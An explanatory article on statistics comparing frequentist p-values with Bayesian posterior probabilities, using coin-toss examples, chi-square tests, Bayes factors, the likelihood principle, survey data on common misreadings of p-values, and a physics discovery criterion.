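# P-values, posterior probabilities, and how to judge whether a statistical model is adequate

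## What p-values and posterior probabilities are

Scientists who describe their data with a statistical model usually want to know whether the model is any good, and p-values and posterior probabilities are both relevant to that question. A p-value is the probability, assuming the model is true, of getting data at least as far from the model's predictions as the observed data. A posterior probability is the degree of belief, given the data, that the model is true. Both are numbers between 0 and 1 and tend to be small when the data fit the model poorly, and researchers often mistake a p-value for a posterior probability.

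P-values and posterior probabilities rest on different meanings of the word "probability", which Cowan and Lista (2025) compare in *Statistics*, a chapter of the handbook that particle physicists use. P-values come from frequentist statistics, where a probability is the long-run frequency of an outcome in a repeatable experiment. A hypothesis is not an outcome, so it has no probability in this sense. Posterior probabilities come from Bayesian statistics, where a probability is a degree of belief and a hypothesis can have one.

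### The model and the discrepancy variable

A model is the full set of assumptions an analyst uses to compute probabilities of data. The hypothesis of interest, such as that a coin is fair or that a drug has no effect, is only one of these assumptions. Others concern noise, sampling and measurement. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) goes further than most textbooks and includes assumptions about the conduct of the analysis, such as that nobody looked at intermediate results and then chose which analyses to present. Calculating a p-value means treating all of these assumptions as correct.

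To compare the data with the model, the analyst needs a number that grows as the data depart from what the model predicts. This is the discrepancy variable, R. When R depends on the data alone, the usual name is "test statistic"; Beaujean, Caldwell and colleagues (2018), in *p-values for Model Evaluation*, prefer the wider term because R may also depend on unknown parameters of the model. If r is the value of R in the data at hand and M is the model, then

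p = P(R ≥ r | M)

where the bar means "given". The analyst supposes that M is true, works out how R would vary over endless repetitions of the experiment, and finds the share of repetitions in which R would be r or more. On a graph of the distribution of R that share is the area under the tail beyond r, hence the other name for a p-value, a tail area.

A p-value calculation assumes M throughout. It doesn't compare M with a rival model or consider how plausible M was to begin with. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which Wasserstein and Lazar introduced in 2016, the American Statistical Association explained that a p-value is about data in relation to a hypothetical explanation and is "not a statement about the explanation itself".

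### Fifteen heads in twenty tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 15 heads. Under the model, heads and tails are equally likely, the tosses are independent, and the experimenter fixed the number of tosses in advance. Each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of heads and tails therefore has the same probability, so we can calculate the probability of any result by counting the sequences that produce it.

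If the only worry is that the coin favors heads, R can be the number of heads. The p-value is then the chance that a fair coin gives 15 or more heads.

| Heads | Sequences with exactly that many | p-value if that many come up |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 77,520 | 0.1316 |
| 14 | 38,760 | 0.0577 |
| 15 | 15,504 | 0.0207 |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.0059 |
| 17 | 1,140 | 0.0013 |
| 18 | 190 | 0.0002 |
| 19 | 20 | 0.00002 |
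| 20 | 1 | 0.000001 |

The rows from 15 to 20 add up to 21,700 sequences, so the one-sided p-value is 21,700 / 1,048,576 = 0.0207. If a coin that favors tails would be just as interesting, the natural choice for R is the distance between the number of heads and 10. The observed distance is 5, so results of 5 heads or fewer now count as well. By symmetry, these add another 21,700 sequences, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0414.

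So the same 20 tosses give two p-values, depending on which departures the analyst decided to count. The p-value also depends on the sampling plan. Suppose the experimenter had planned to keep tossing until the fifth tail, which came on toss 20. The result is still 15 heads and 5 tails. But with R as the number of heads before the fifth tail, the one-sided p-value is the chance of at most 4 tails in the first 19 tosses, which is 5,036 / 524,288, or 0.0096. Both calculations assume a fair coin, but the stopping rule is also part of the model, and changing it changes the set of results that might have occurred.

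### Chi-square

Most measurements are not counts of heads. A more typical case is a set of points, each with an error bar, and a curve that the model predicts they should follow. The standard discrepancy variable for such data is chi-square:

χ² = Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the i-th measured value, fᵢ is the model's prediction for it, and σᵢ is the known standard deviation of the measurement error. Each term is the square of the difference between measurement and prediction, in standard deviations, so a difference of one standard deviation adds 1 and a difference of three adds 9. Beaujean and colleagues give an example with five points, where the differences are 0.3, −0.1, −0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations. The squares add up to χ² = 0.94, which is a very close fit for five points, and p is about 0.97.

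If the model is right and the errors are independent and Gaussian, χ² has a known distribution that depends only on the degrees of freedom. For a model with nothing left to adjust, the degrees of freedom equal the number of data points. Fitting the model's parameters to the same data lowers them. The mean of the distribution equals the degrees of freedom, so 25 points with no fitted parameters should give a χ² near 25. A χ² of 38 on 25 degrees of freedom is rather high, and the tail area beyond it is about 0.046.

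This might mean that the curve is wrong, but the error bars are also part of the model. If the experimenter had set every σᵢ to 80% of its correct value, correcting them would multiply χ² by 0.64, reducing it from 38 to 24.3 and raising p to about 0.50 without changing the curve.

Chi-square doesn't depend on the signs of the misses or the order of the points, which an analyst might also care about. Ten points in a row above the curve therefore count for no more than ten points scattered on both sides of it with misses of the same size. Beaujean and colleagues describe another discrepancy variable that is sensitive to such runs. It adds up the squared misses within each unbroken run on one side of the curve and keeps the largest total.

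### Why p-values are flat when the model is true

If a model is true and the data are continuous, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, although many people would guess that large ones are more likely. Cowan and Lista state this result without proof, but the proof takes only a few lines.

Pick any number c between 0 and 1. Since R is continuous, there is some threshold t that R reaches or passes with probability exactly c under the model: P(R ≥ t | M) = c. Now, the further out r lies, the smaller the tail area beyond it. So the p-value comes out at c or less when r is at t or beyond, and otherwise it does not. If the model is true, r lands there with probability c. Therefore

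P(p ≤ c | M) = c for every c between 0 and 1

and that is the definition of a flat, or uniform, distribution. Mathematicians call the step the probability integral transform. It works for any continuous R whatever the shape of its distribution, because the p-value replaces R with its rank in that distribution.

A true model therefore gives a p-value below 0.05 one time in twenty, above 0.95 equally often, and below 0.5 half the time.

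The proof assumes that the p-value is exact, meaning that the analyst used the real distribution of R under the model and did not first adjust the model to the data. It also assumes that every part of the model is true, including its description of the noise. Beaujean and colleagues note that p-values shift toward 0 if the analyst has underestimated the fluctuations in the data, and toward 1 if the analyst has overestimated them. P-values are useful because their distribution is flat when these assumptions hold but concentrates near 0 when the model is false in a way to which R is sensitive.

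With discrete data, such as the coin tosses, the argument fails at its first step, because for most values of c there is no threshold that R reaches with probability exactly c. Twenty tosses can produce only 21 different counts of heads, and so 21 one-sided p-values. The table above shows that none of these lies between 0.0207 and 0.0577, so a fair coin gives a p-value of 0.05 or less with probability 0.0207, not 0.05. Plotted against c, the probability of a p-value at or below c rises in steps. It equals c at the 21 attainable values and is less than c between them. The two-sided p-value has even larger steps. Ten heads, the least discrepant result possible, gives p = 1, and this happens in 17.6% of experiments with a fair coin.

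### Posterior probabilities

A posterior probability starts from a list of models instead of a single one. Call them M₁, M₂ and so on, and call the data D. Before looking at D, the analyst gives each model a prior probability P(Mᵢ), the degree of belief in it at that stage, and the priors add up to 1. Each model also yields P(D | Mᵢ), the probability of the data under that model. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

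P(Mᵢ | D) = P(D | Mᵢ) P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability of Mᵢ. If a model has an adjustable parameter θ, the analyst must also state a prior for θ, and the probability of the data under the model is then an average over the possible values of θ, with that prior supplying the weights:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

P(D | M) is not a p-value. It concerns the data that actually occurred and leaves out more extreme data that might have occurred. For the coin it is the probability of exactly 15 heads, 15,504 / 1,048,576 = 0.0148, where the one-sided p-value is 0.0207. (For continuous data it is a probability density.)

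The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over every model being considered, so it can't be computed from one model alone. Beaujean and colleagues illustrate the method with the search for neutrinoless double beta decay, a hypothetical form of radioactivity that would add a signal to the energies recorded in a detector. They compare a model in which the recorded energies come only from background radiation with one in which they come from background plus the signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the data have probability 0.02 under the background-only model and 0.10 under the model with the signal, and that each model has a prior of one half. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for the signal is 0.10 / (0.02 + 0.10), or 83%.

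Now a colleague points out a third possible model, a background source that nobody had considered, under which the data have probability 0.30. With priors of one third each, the posterior for the signal falls to 0.10 / (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.30), or 24%, although neither the data nor the signal model has changed. The 83% was correct only if the first two models were the only ones possible. A set of models is complete if it contains the true model. Posterior probabilities are degrees of belief in the models' truth only if the set is complete, or if the analyst is willing to act as though it were. Beaujean and colleagues turn to p-values because they think the set is incomplete in most real analyses.

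### Where the two ideas came from

Tail areas are older than their name. In 1710 John Arbuthnot observed that births of boys had outnumbered births of girls in London in each of 82 successive years, worked out that the chance of this was 1 in 2⁸² if either sex was equally likely to be ahead, and credited divine providence. The modern form dates from Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, the paper that introduced the chi-square test. One of Pearson's examples used 26,306 throws of twelve dice, with a record of how many dice in each throw showed a five or a six. Against the prediction for fair dice he found χ² = 43.87 and P = 0.000016, and concluded that the dice favored the high numbers. He then replaced the fair chance of 1/3 with 0.3377, the proportion actually observed. Chi-square dropped to 17.78 and P rose to 0.1227, so that the throws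 were consistent with dice biased to that degree. (Pearson made no allowance for having taken the 0.3377 from the same throws. Statisticians later corrected the rule.)

Fisher (1925) brought the method to working scientists in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. He credited Pearson with the distribution, printed a short table of chi-square values for selected values of P, and suggested "a conventional line at .05" for deciding when a discrepancy is real. Greenland (2023) reports in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* that the term "P-value" was in use by the 1920s.

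Posterior probability began with a problem in Bayes's *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*. Given how often an event has happened and how often it has failed, how probable is it that its unknown chance lies between two stated values? For example, if a coin lands heads 15 times and tails 5 times, how probable is it that its chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6? Richard Price sent the essay to the Royal Society after Bayes's death. According to Todhunter's *Bayes*, it appeared in the Society's volume for 1763, which was published in 1764. Pierre-Simon Laplace independently reached the same principle in 1774 and stated it for any list of possible causes of an event. The use of posterior probabilities to test scientific hypotheses owes most to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. His *Theory of Probability* (1939) gave an exact hypothesis, such as "this effect is zero",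 its own prior probability and compared it with the alternative that the effect has some other, unknown size.

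## Why a p-value alone cannot give the probability of a model

The probability that a model is true depends on the prior probabilities and the rival models as well as the data, so p = 0.04 does not mean that the model has a 4% chance of being true. For the coin that landed heads 15 times in 20 tosses, the two-sided p-value is 0.041. Bayes' theorem can give a probability of 0.07, 0.88 or more than 0.999 that the coin is fair, depending on which prior probabilities and rival models we choose.

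### The two missing inputs

Suppose an analyst knows the p-value of a model M₀ and nothing else about the data. Bayes' theorem applies to this piece of information as it would to any other. Beaujean and colleagues write the result as

P(M₀ | p) = P(p | M₀) P(M₀) / Σᵢ P(p | Mᵢ) P(Mᵢ)

where the sum runs over M₀ and all its rivals. Throughout, p is the p-value calculated under M₀. P(p | M₁) therefore describes how often data from the rival M₁ would give M₀ that p-value. (For continuous data it is a probability density.)

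An exact p-value has a flat distribution when its model is true, so P(p | M₀) = 1 whatever p happens to be. If there is only one rival, and we write π for the prior probability of M₀ and f(p) for P(p | M₁), the formula becomes

P(M₀ | p) = π / (π + (1 − π) f(p))

The p-value calculation supplies neither π nor f. If f(p) is fixed at some positive value, the posterior goes from 0 to 1 as π does. If π is fixed at one half, the posterior can still take any value strictly between 0 and 1, depending on how small or large f(p) is. Any given p-value is therefore consistent with any posterior probability strictly between 0 and 1, so no formula can determine the posterior from p alone.

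The formula also shows that p affects the posterior only through f, which depends on the rival model. Beaujean and colleagues suggest f(p) = c·e^(−cp) as a rough description of a poor model. A large c means that the test easily distinguishes this rival from M₀, so data from the rival would usually give M₀ a p-value close to 0. With equal priors, p = 0.04 and c = 20, f(p) is about 9 and the posterior of M₀ is 0.10. If c is 500 instead, f(p) is about one in a million and the posterior is above 0.9999, because data from that rival would nearly always have produced a p-value far below 0.04. Even as p approaches 0, the posterior falls only to 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.05 when c = 20.

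Sometimes the missing inputs are available, but the analyst has to add them to the p-value. In certain one-sided problems, there is a prior that makes the posterior equal to p. An analyst with thousands of tests can also use them to estimate how often the tested model is true.

### The exact data, the exact p-value and the threshold

The answer also depends on which fact about the data goes into Bayes' theorem, and people often confuse three such facts. The first is the exact result, 15 heads. The second, "p equals 0.041", is less specific because 5 heads would give the same two-sided p-value. The third, "p is at most 0.041", covers every count from 0 to 5 and from 15 to 20. For this coin, "p < 0.05" is equivalent to the third, because the next higher possible two-sided p-value is 0.115, for 14 heads.

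The probability of exactly 15 heads in 20 tosses is 0.0148 for a fair coin and 0.2023 for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The probability of a p-value of exactly 0.041 is 0.0296 for the fair coin and 0.2023 for the biased one, and the probability of a p-value of at most 0.041 is 0.0414 for the fair coin and 0.6172 for the biased one. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the coin is fair given 15 heads is 0.0148 / (0.0148 + 0.2023) = 0.07. The table gives this and other cases.

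| Rival to the fair coin: chance of heads | Prior for "fair" | Posterior given 15 heads | Posterior given p = 0.041 | Posterior given p ≤ 0.041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Unknown, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.9998 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Every row uses the same tosses. "Fair" does better against a 0.9 chance of heads than against 0.75, because a coin with a 0.9 chance would usually give about 18 heads, so 15 is a rather poor fit for it too. The evenly spread bias gives each count from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1/21, which is about a quarter of the probability of 15 heads under a chance of 0.75. A prior of 0.99 might suit a coin taken from someone's pocket. Against a chance of 0.75, the tosses then cut the odds that the coin is fair from 99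 to 1 to about 7 to 1, so "fair" is still more probable.

In the last row, the 15 heads raise the probability that the coin is fair from 0.5 to 0.9998. They are unlikely if the coin is fair, but about 4,300 times less likely if its chance of heads is 0.25. A small p-value can therefore accompany a rise in the model's probability. The one-sided p-value of 0.0207, which only 15 heads can produce, also leads to 0.9998, so the rise does not occur only because the two-sided p-value ignores the direction of the discrepancy. A sensible analyst would begin to consider a third model after seeing this result, but 0.9998 is the correct posterior if one of the two models has to be true.

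The column for p ≤ 0.041 may help explain why the misreading is tempting. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads gives a p-value that low 99% of the time. With equal priors, the posterior probability of "fair" given only that p ≤ 0.041 is therefore 0.0414 / (0.0414 + 0.9887) = 0.04, almost the same as the p-value. The misreading is nearly right when the priors are equal, the rival model almost always gives a significant result, and the analyst knows only that p fell below the threshold. If the analyst knows that there were exactly 15 heads, the probability of "fair" is 0.32, eight times as high.

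### "Improbable if true, therefore probably false"

In *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, a 1994 psychology article, Cohen traced the misreading to a faulty version of a valid argument called modus tollens. In the valid argument, the data can't occur if the hypothesis is true, so if they do occur, the hypothesis is false. In the faulty version, the data are merely very unlikely if the hypothesis is true, and the conclusion is that the hypothesis is very unlikely. Cohen borrowed a counterexample from Pollard and Richardson: if a person is American, that person is probably not a member of Congress; this person is a member of Congress; therefore this person is probably not American.

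Both premises are true, since fewer than one American in 600,000 sits in Congress. The trouble, as Cook (2011), in *Significance testing and Congress*, points out, is that members are even rarer among people who are not American. (The Constitution in fact requires members to be citizens.)

Bayes' theorem shows why the deductive version is safe. If the data are impossible under a model, the numerator for that model is zero, and so is its posterior probability, whatever the priors and the other models, provided that one of the others allows the data. If the numerator is slightly above zero, the posterior depends on how it compares with the other terms in the denominator. Improbability alone cannot refute a hypothesis, because any particular sequence of 20 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of less than one in a million, so every sequence would refute fairness. Tail areas avoid this problem,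 since many sequences have large ones, but they still do not account for rival models.

Cohen also gave an example whose prior is a plain frequency, which avoids the objection that the priors in the coin example are arbitrary. About 2% of adults have schizophrenia, and a hypothetical screening test is positive for 95% of those who have it and 3% of those who don't. The hypothesis is that a particular person does not have schizophrenia. A positive test has a probability of only 0.03 under this hypothesis, so the result is significant at the 5% level. But among 1,000 adults, the test would flag about 19 people with schizophrenia and 29 without, so someone who tests positive has a 61% chance of not having it.

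Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, give a more extreme example, HIV screening of people in no known risk group. They assume that 1 person in 10,000 is infected, and that the test detects 99.9% of infections and gives a false positive for 1 in 10,000 uninfected people. After a positive test, the p-value for "not infected" is 0.0001, yet the probability of not being infected is one half. The p-value is 300 times smaller than in Cohen's example, but the posterior is only slightly lower because infection is so much rarer than schizophrenia.

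Even a strict frequentist can accept both calculations, because every number in them is a frequency in a population. The case against the misreading therefore doesn't depend on accepting degrees of belief. A scientific theory usually has no such population, so a frequentist would not assign it any probability, including 0.04. Cohen objected to rejecting a hypothesis of "no effect" and then treating some favored theory as confirmed. He didn't conclude that every test needs a prior, and he defended the practice, common in physics and astronomy, of taking a precise prediction from a theory and trying to refute it.

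### One minus p, and large p-values

Because p is not the probability of the model, 1 − p is not the probability of the alternative. For the coin, 1 − 0.041 = 0.959 is the probability that a fair coin gives between 6 and 14 heads. In the table, the probability of the rival given 15 heads is 0.93 in the first row, 0.12 in the fourth and 0.0002 in the last.

A large p-value is also not the probability that the model is right. Ten heads in 20 tosses give a two-sided p-value of 1 for a fair coin, but nobody should be certain that a coin is fair after 20 tosses. A coin whose chance of heads is 0.55 gives exactly 10 heads with probability 0.159, against 0.176 for a fair coin, so with equal priors on the two models, the posterior for "fair" is only 0.53. The p-value for the 0.55 model, based on the distance from its expected count of 11 heads, is 0.82. The two p-values add up to 1.82, but the probabilities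 of two mutually exclusive models can't add up to more than 1.

Collecting more data doesn't turn a p-value into the probability of a model either. If the set of models is complete and the models can be distinguished using the data, the posterior probability of the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows, but the true model's p-value remains uniformly distributed.

It is a related mistake to read a large p-value as evidence that there is no effect. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026), researchers at Manchester, Oxford and Arkansas found that academic papers typically interpret non-significant results as "no difference" or "no effect".

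### The American Statistical Association's statement

The association's 2016 statement was its first position on a specific matter of statistical practice. Wasserstein and Lazar trace it to a question that George Cobb, a retired professor of statistics, posted on one of the association's forums in 2014. He asked why so many colleges teach p = 0.05, and answered that they teach it because journals use it, and that journals use it because people learned it in college. The association's board had Wasserstein assemble more than two dozen experts with differing views, 20 of whom met for two days in October 2015. Several months of drafting followed.

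One of the statement's six principles is that a p-value shows neither how likely the hypothesis is to be true nor how likely it is that chance alone produced the data. The second misreading is common and amounts to the same mistake, because "chance alone" is usually another name for the hypothesis under test. Another principle is that a p-value by itself is not a good measure of evidence. A value near 0.05 is only weak evidence against a hypothesis, and a fairly large one is not evidence in its favor, since many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. Under the remaining principles, a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a model, but researchers should not rely on thresholds, report results selectively or confuse significance with the size of an effect.

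Wasserstein and Lazar say that nothing in the statement was new. They also report that the drafters debated the remark about p-values near 0.05 at some length. The drafters left out alternative hypotheses and statistical power to keep the text simple, which not everyone in the group liked. This omission made the statement less useful, because a reader learns that a p-value is not the probability of a hypothesis but gets little explanation of what else one would need to calculate that probability.

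### How common the misreading is

Most surveys of the misreading descend from one that Michael Oakes gave to 70 British academic psychologists in 1986. It describes an experiment with a p-value of 0.01 and lists six conclusions, all false. *Misinterpretations of Significance* (Haller and Krauss, 2002) put the same conclusions to psychologists and students in Germany. *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions* (Hefter, 2026) reports figures for each conclusion from 157 psychology students who had taken at least one statistics course. The table shows the percentages who accepted the three conclusions about the probability of a hypothesis. H₀ is the hypothesis that there is no difference, and H₁ is the hypothesis that there is a difference.

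| Conclusion accepted (%) | British psychologists, 1986 (70) | German students, 2002 (44) | German lecturers in other subjects, 2002 (39) | German statistics teachers, 2002 (30) | German students, 2026 (157) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have found the probability of H₀ | 36 | 32 | 26 | 17 | 33 |
| We can deduce the probability of H₁ | 66 | 59 | 33 | 33 | 63 |
| We know the probability that rejecting H₀ is a mistake | 86 | 68 | 67 | 73 | 55 |
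| At least one of the six | 97 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 98 |

As Gigerenzer and colleagues explain, rejecting H₀ is a mistake only if H₀ is true, so the conclusion about mistakes makes essentially the same claim as the one about the probability of H₀. Yet 73% of the statistics teachers accepted the claim in one wording and 17% in the other, which makes it hard to say what share of researchers misread p-values in this way. The headline figures overstate that share because they count anyone who made at least one of six errors. Cohen, for example, cited 68 of Oakes's 70 psychologists as having made this error, but 68 is the number who accepted at least one of the six conclusions.

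Some of the wrong answers are also guesses. When Hefter weighted each answer by how certain the students said they were, only 36% of them were on balance misinformed. A text of about 400 words contrasting p-values with Bayesian probabilities improved their scores on a test right afterwards. Guessing can't explain all the wrong answers, though. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond psychology*, surveyed 1,479 researchers and students across the sciences in China, and 89% accepted at least one of four false conclusions. Their average confidence was above 3.8 on a scale of 1 to 5.

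In the newest survey, *Not a panacea*, Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues (2026) gave 121 German-speaking medical students three invented abstracts, each with six false statements. The students accepted about two or three of these per abstract on average, and those further along in their studies did no better. When asked about a correctly conducted test with p = 0.72, 22% agreed that there must be a calculation error, but if the model is true, a p-value of 0.72 or more occurs 28% of the time.

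Professional statisticians do badly too, but their answers are harder to interpret. In *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022) asked what a p-value of 0.024 shows about H₀. Among 64 statisticians and epidemiologists, 73% answered that it shows H₀ to be improbable, as did 53% of 75 doctoral students. The test alone does not show this. But someone who already found the effect plausible could reasonably think H₀ improbable after such a result, and some of the statisticians may have had that in mind.

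Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants in all. They found misreadings in every kind of group, from undergraduates to statistics teachers, but the questions and samples differed too much for them to calculate an overall rate. They also found mistakes in the questionnaires. In one, all three answers offered for the meaning of a p-value were wrong. Two others marked as correct the statement that p = 0.001 lets us conclude that a difference is not due to chance.

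## The case for judging models by posterior probabilities

Many Bayesians think that scientists should calculate posterior probabilities and stop relying on p-values. They argue that scientists collect data to find out how credible a hypothesis is, and that only a posterior probability measures this. Harold Jeffreys built his methods on this view in the 1930s. Dennis Lindley, who began as a frequentist, later defended it in its strictest form, and James Berger is one of its best-known recent advocates. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) showed that the posterior probability of a hypothesis can differ from the p-value by a factor of ten.

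In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) argues that probability is the only sound measure of uncertainty. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a treatment works. She can imagine drawing a ball from an urn and adjust the share of red balls until drawing a red one seems as likely to her as the treatment working. That share is her probability that the treatment works. Shares of balls obey the rules of probability, so Lindley concludes that her degrees of belief should obey them too. If they don't, someone can offer her a set of bets that she considers fair but is certain to lose money on.

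P-values break these rules if we treat them as degrees of belief. If a coin lands heads in ten of 20 tosses, the p-value is 1 for the hypothesis that the coin is fair and 0.82 for the hypothesis that its chance of heads is 55%. Someone who used these p-values as degrees of belief would pay $1 for a ticket worth $1 if the first hypothesis is true, and 82 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the second is true. At most one ticket can pay out, so the buyer loses at least 82 cents. Careful frequentists don't use p-values as degrees of belief, and Lindley admits that such a trap rarely works against significance levels. He is more worried about combining and comparing them, because he says that "significant at 5%", unlike a probability of 5%, changes its meaning with the sample size.

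### Bayes factors

To compare two models, we can divide Bayes' theorem for one by Bayes' theorem for the other. The denominator cancels, leaving

P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

The ratio in the first square brackets is the Bayes factor, so the posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds. For the 15 heads in 20 tosses, the Bayes factor for a 75% chance of heads over a fair coin is 13.7. Everyone who compares these two models multiplies by the same number, whatever their prior odds, which is why Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, treat it as the evidence that the data provide. (The name apparently comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the method to Alan Turing as well as Jeffreys.)

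Bayes factors can also support a hypothesis of no difference. Kass and Raftery describe biologists who expected a mutation to be equally common in two lines of *E. coli* bacteria. The proportions were about equal, and a chi-square test did not reject equality. But the biologists knew that a non-significant result doesn't measure how strongly the data support equality. A Bayes factor would measure this by comparing equality with a stated alternative, and data from 12 other strains indicated how large a difference to expect under that alternative.

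Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, define evidence as something that changes how credible a hypothesis is. They argue that data support a hypothesis only if rival hypotheses predict the data less well. They point out that a hypothesis like "the coin favors heads" needs a prior distribution for the probability of heads before it can predict anything.

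An analyst can compute a Bayes factor from just two models, neither of which has to be true. But the analyst needs a complete set of models to convert the Bayes factor into the probability that one of them is true.

### Outcomes that did not occur

Jeffreys also objected that a tail area counts results that might have happened but did not. A standard example comes from *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976). A coin lands heads 9 times and tails 3 times, and we want to know whether it favors heads.

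As with the 15 heads in 20 tosses, the one-sided p-value depends on the sampling plan. If the experimenter planned 12 tosses, it is the chance of 9 or more heads, which is 299 / 4,096, or 0.073. If the experimenter planned to stop at the third tail, it is the chance of at most 2 tails in the first 11 tosses, which is 67 / 2,048, or 0.033. The textbook chapter *The likelihood principle* notes that a test at the 5% level therefore rejects fairness under the second plan but not the first, although the tosses came out the same.

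For a coin whose chance of heads is θ, the probability of the result is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. These likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. If the alternative to a fair coin is that θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the Bayes factor in favor of a fair coin is 0.70 under both plans. With equal priors, the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.41.

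The likelihood principle is the claim that all the evidence about θ is in the likelihood. It follows from Bayes' theorem, but Berger and Wolpert (1988) present an argument by Allan Birnbaum that doesn't use priors. Suppose a separate, fair coin flip decides whether the experimenter fixes the number of tosses or the number of tails. If we know the result was 9 heads and 3 tails, we learn nothing more about θ by finding out which plan was used, because the odds that the number of tosses was fixed are 220 to 55, or 4 to 1, whatever θ is. The result should therefore be the same evidence about θ whichever plan the flip chose. And once the flip has chosen a plan, the other plan should be irrelevant. Together, these two premises imply that 9 heads and 3 tails are the same evidence under either plan, even when there is no flip.

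Frequentists accept the first premise in many other problems, and Berger and Wolpert think the second is about as obvious as anything in statistics. But they report that Birnbaum himself later came close to rejecting the principle.

Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, adds that the set of possible results is often hard to define. A biologist may end up with 43 plants because others died or the money ran out, and repeating the experiment might produce a different number. Lindley suggests replying "where did you get that sample space?" when frequentists ask a Bayesian where the prior came from.

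### The frequentist reply

In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), David Cox replied that Bayesians avoid the stopping rule by answering a different question. A significance test concerns how often a procedure would give such a striking result if the hypothesis were true, and the stopping rule is part of that procedure. In *Statistical “reforms” without philosophy are blind* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls it an asset of p-values that they change with stopping rules and selective reporting.

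*Blogging the likelihood principle* (2012) describes an experimenter who keeps taking measurements until their average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens at measurement 169. If the sample size had been fixed in advance, the two-sided p-value would be 0.05. But an experimenter who is willing to go on forever will eventually reach 1.96 standard errors even if the true mean is zero. Under the likelihood principle, the measurements provide the same evidence as they would if the experimenter had planned to take 169.

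Bayesians can reply that it is not strong evidence in either case. If the alternative hypothesis gives the mean a normal prior centered on zero, with the same standard deviation as a single measurement, the Bayes factor is 1.9 in favor of a mean of exactly zero. Experimenters also can't easily cheat with a Bayes factor. If the mean really is zero, the Bayes factor against zero averages 1 at every stage, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the experimenter continues. This protection requires a proper prior, chosen in advance, that puts some probability on exactly zero. If the analyst instead spreads belief evenly over all values of the mean, the central 95% of the posterior will exclude zero, or only just touch it, whenever this experimenter stops.

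Lindsey (1997), in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, takes a middle position. He describes an experimenter who makes four trials but reports only the first three if the fourth is a failure. The reported likelihood is then misleading because it omits a result. Bayesians would want that result too, so this is not a problem for Bayes' theorem itself. His other point is stronger. Anyone who stops at a set number of heads has to watch the order of the tosses, and if every head is followed by exactly four tails, the tosses are clearly not independent. The usual likelihood ignores this order because it depends only on the totals. So the stopping rule may be irrelevant to θ if the model is right, but checking the model still requires a full record of the experiment.

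### A search for neutrinoless double beta decay

Caldwell and Kröninger (2006), in *Signal discovery in sparse spectra*, show how to use a posterior probability to decide whether physicists have made a discovery. They planned their analysis for GERDA, an experiment that looked for neutrinoless double beta decay in germanium. The decay can occur only if neutrinos are their own antiparticles. It would add a narrow peak at 2,039 keV to the recorded energies, while background radiation should be spread evenly over the 100 keV around the peak.

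Caldwell and Kröninger compare two hypotheses: all the events are background, or some come from the decay. They divide the energy range into bins 1 keV wide and assume that the count in each bin follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. If B is the expected number of background events and S is the expected number of signal events, then

P(D | signal) = ∫∫ P(D | S, B) P(S) P(B) dS dB

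For the background-only hypothesis, they set S to zero and average over B alone.

They had to choose three priors:

- Each hypothesis gets a prior probability of one half, because theorists disagreed about the nature of neutrinos and the experimental evidence was unclear.
- The prior for B is Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to half its mean. The mean is 10 events for the planned exposure of 100 kilogram-years.
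- The prior for S is flat from zero up to a maximum based on earlier experiments, which works out at about 82 events for that exposure.

They propose claiming a discovery if the posterior probability of the background-only model is at most 0.0001, and evidence for the decay if that probability is at most 0.01. Physicists must choose the criterion before they analyze the data.

Caldwell and Kröninger tested the method on simulated experiments. With a decay half-life of 2 × 10²⁵ years, or about 20 signal events, more than 97% of 1,000 experiments led to a discovery. None did when there was no signal. With a half-life of 5 × 10²⁵ years, or about 8 expected signal events, half of the experiments would lead to a discovery.

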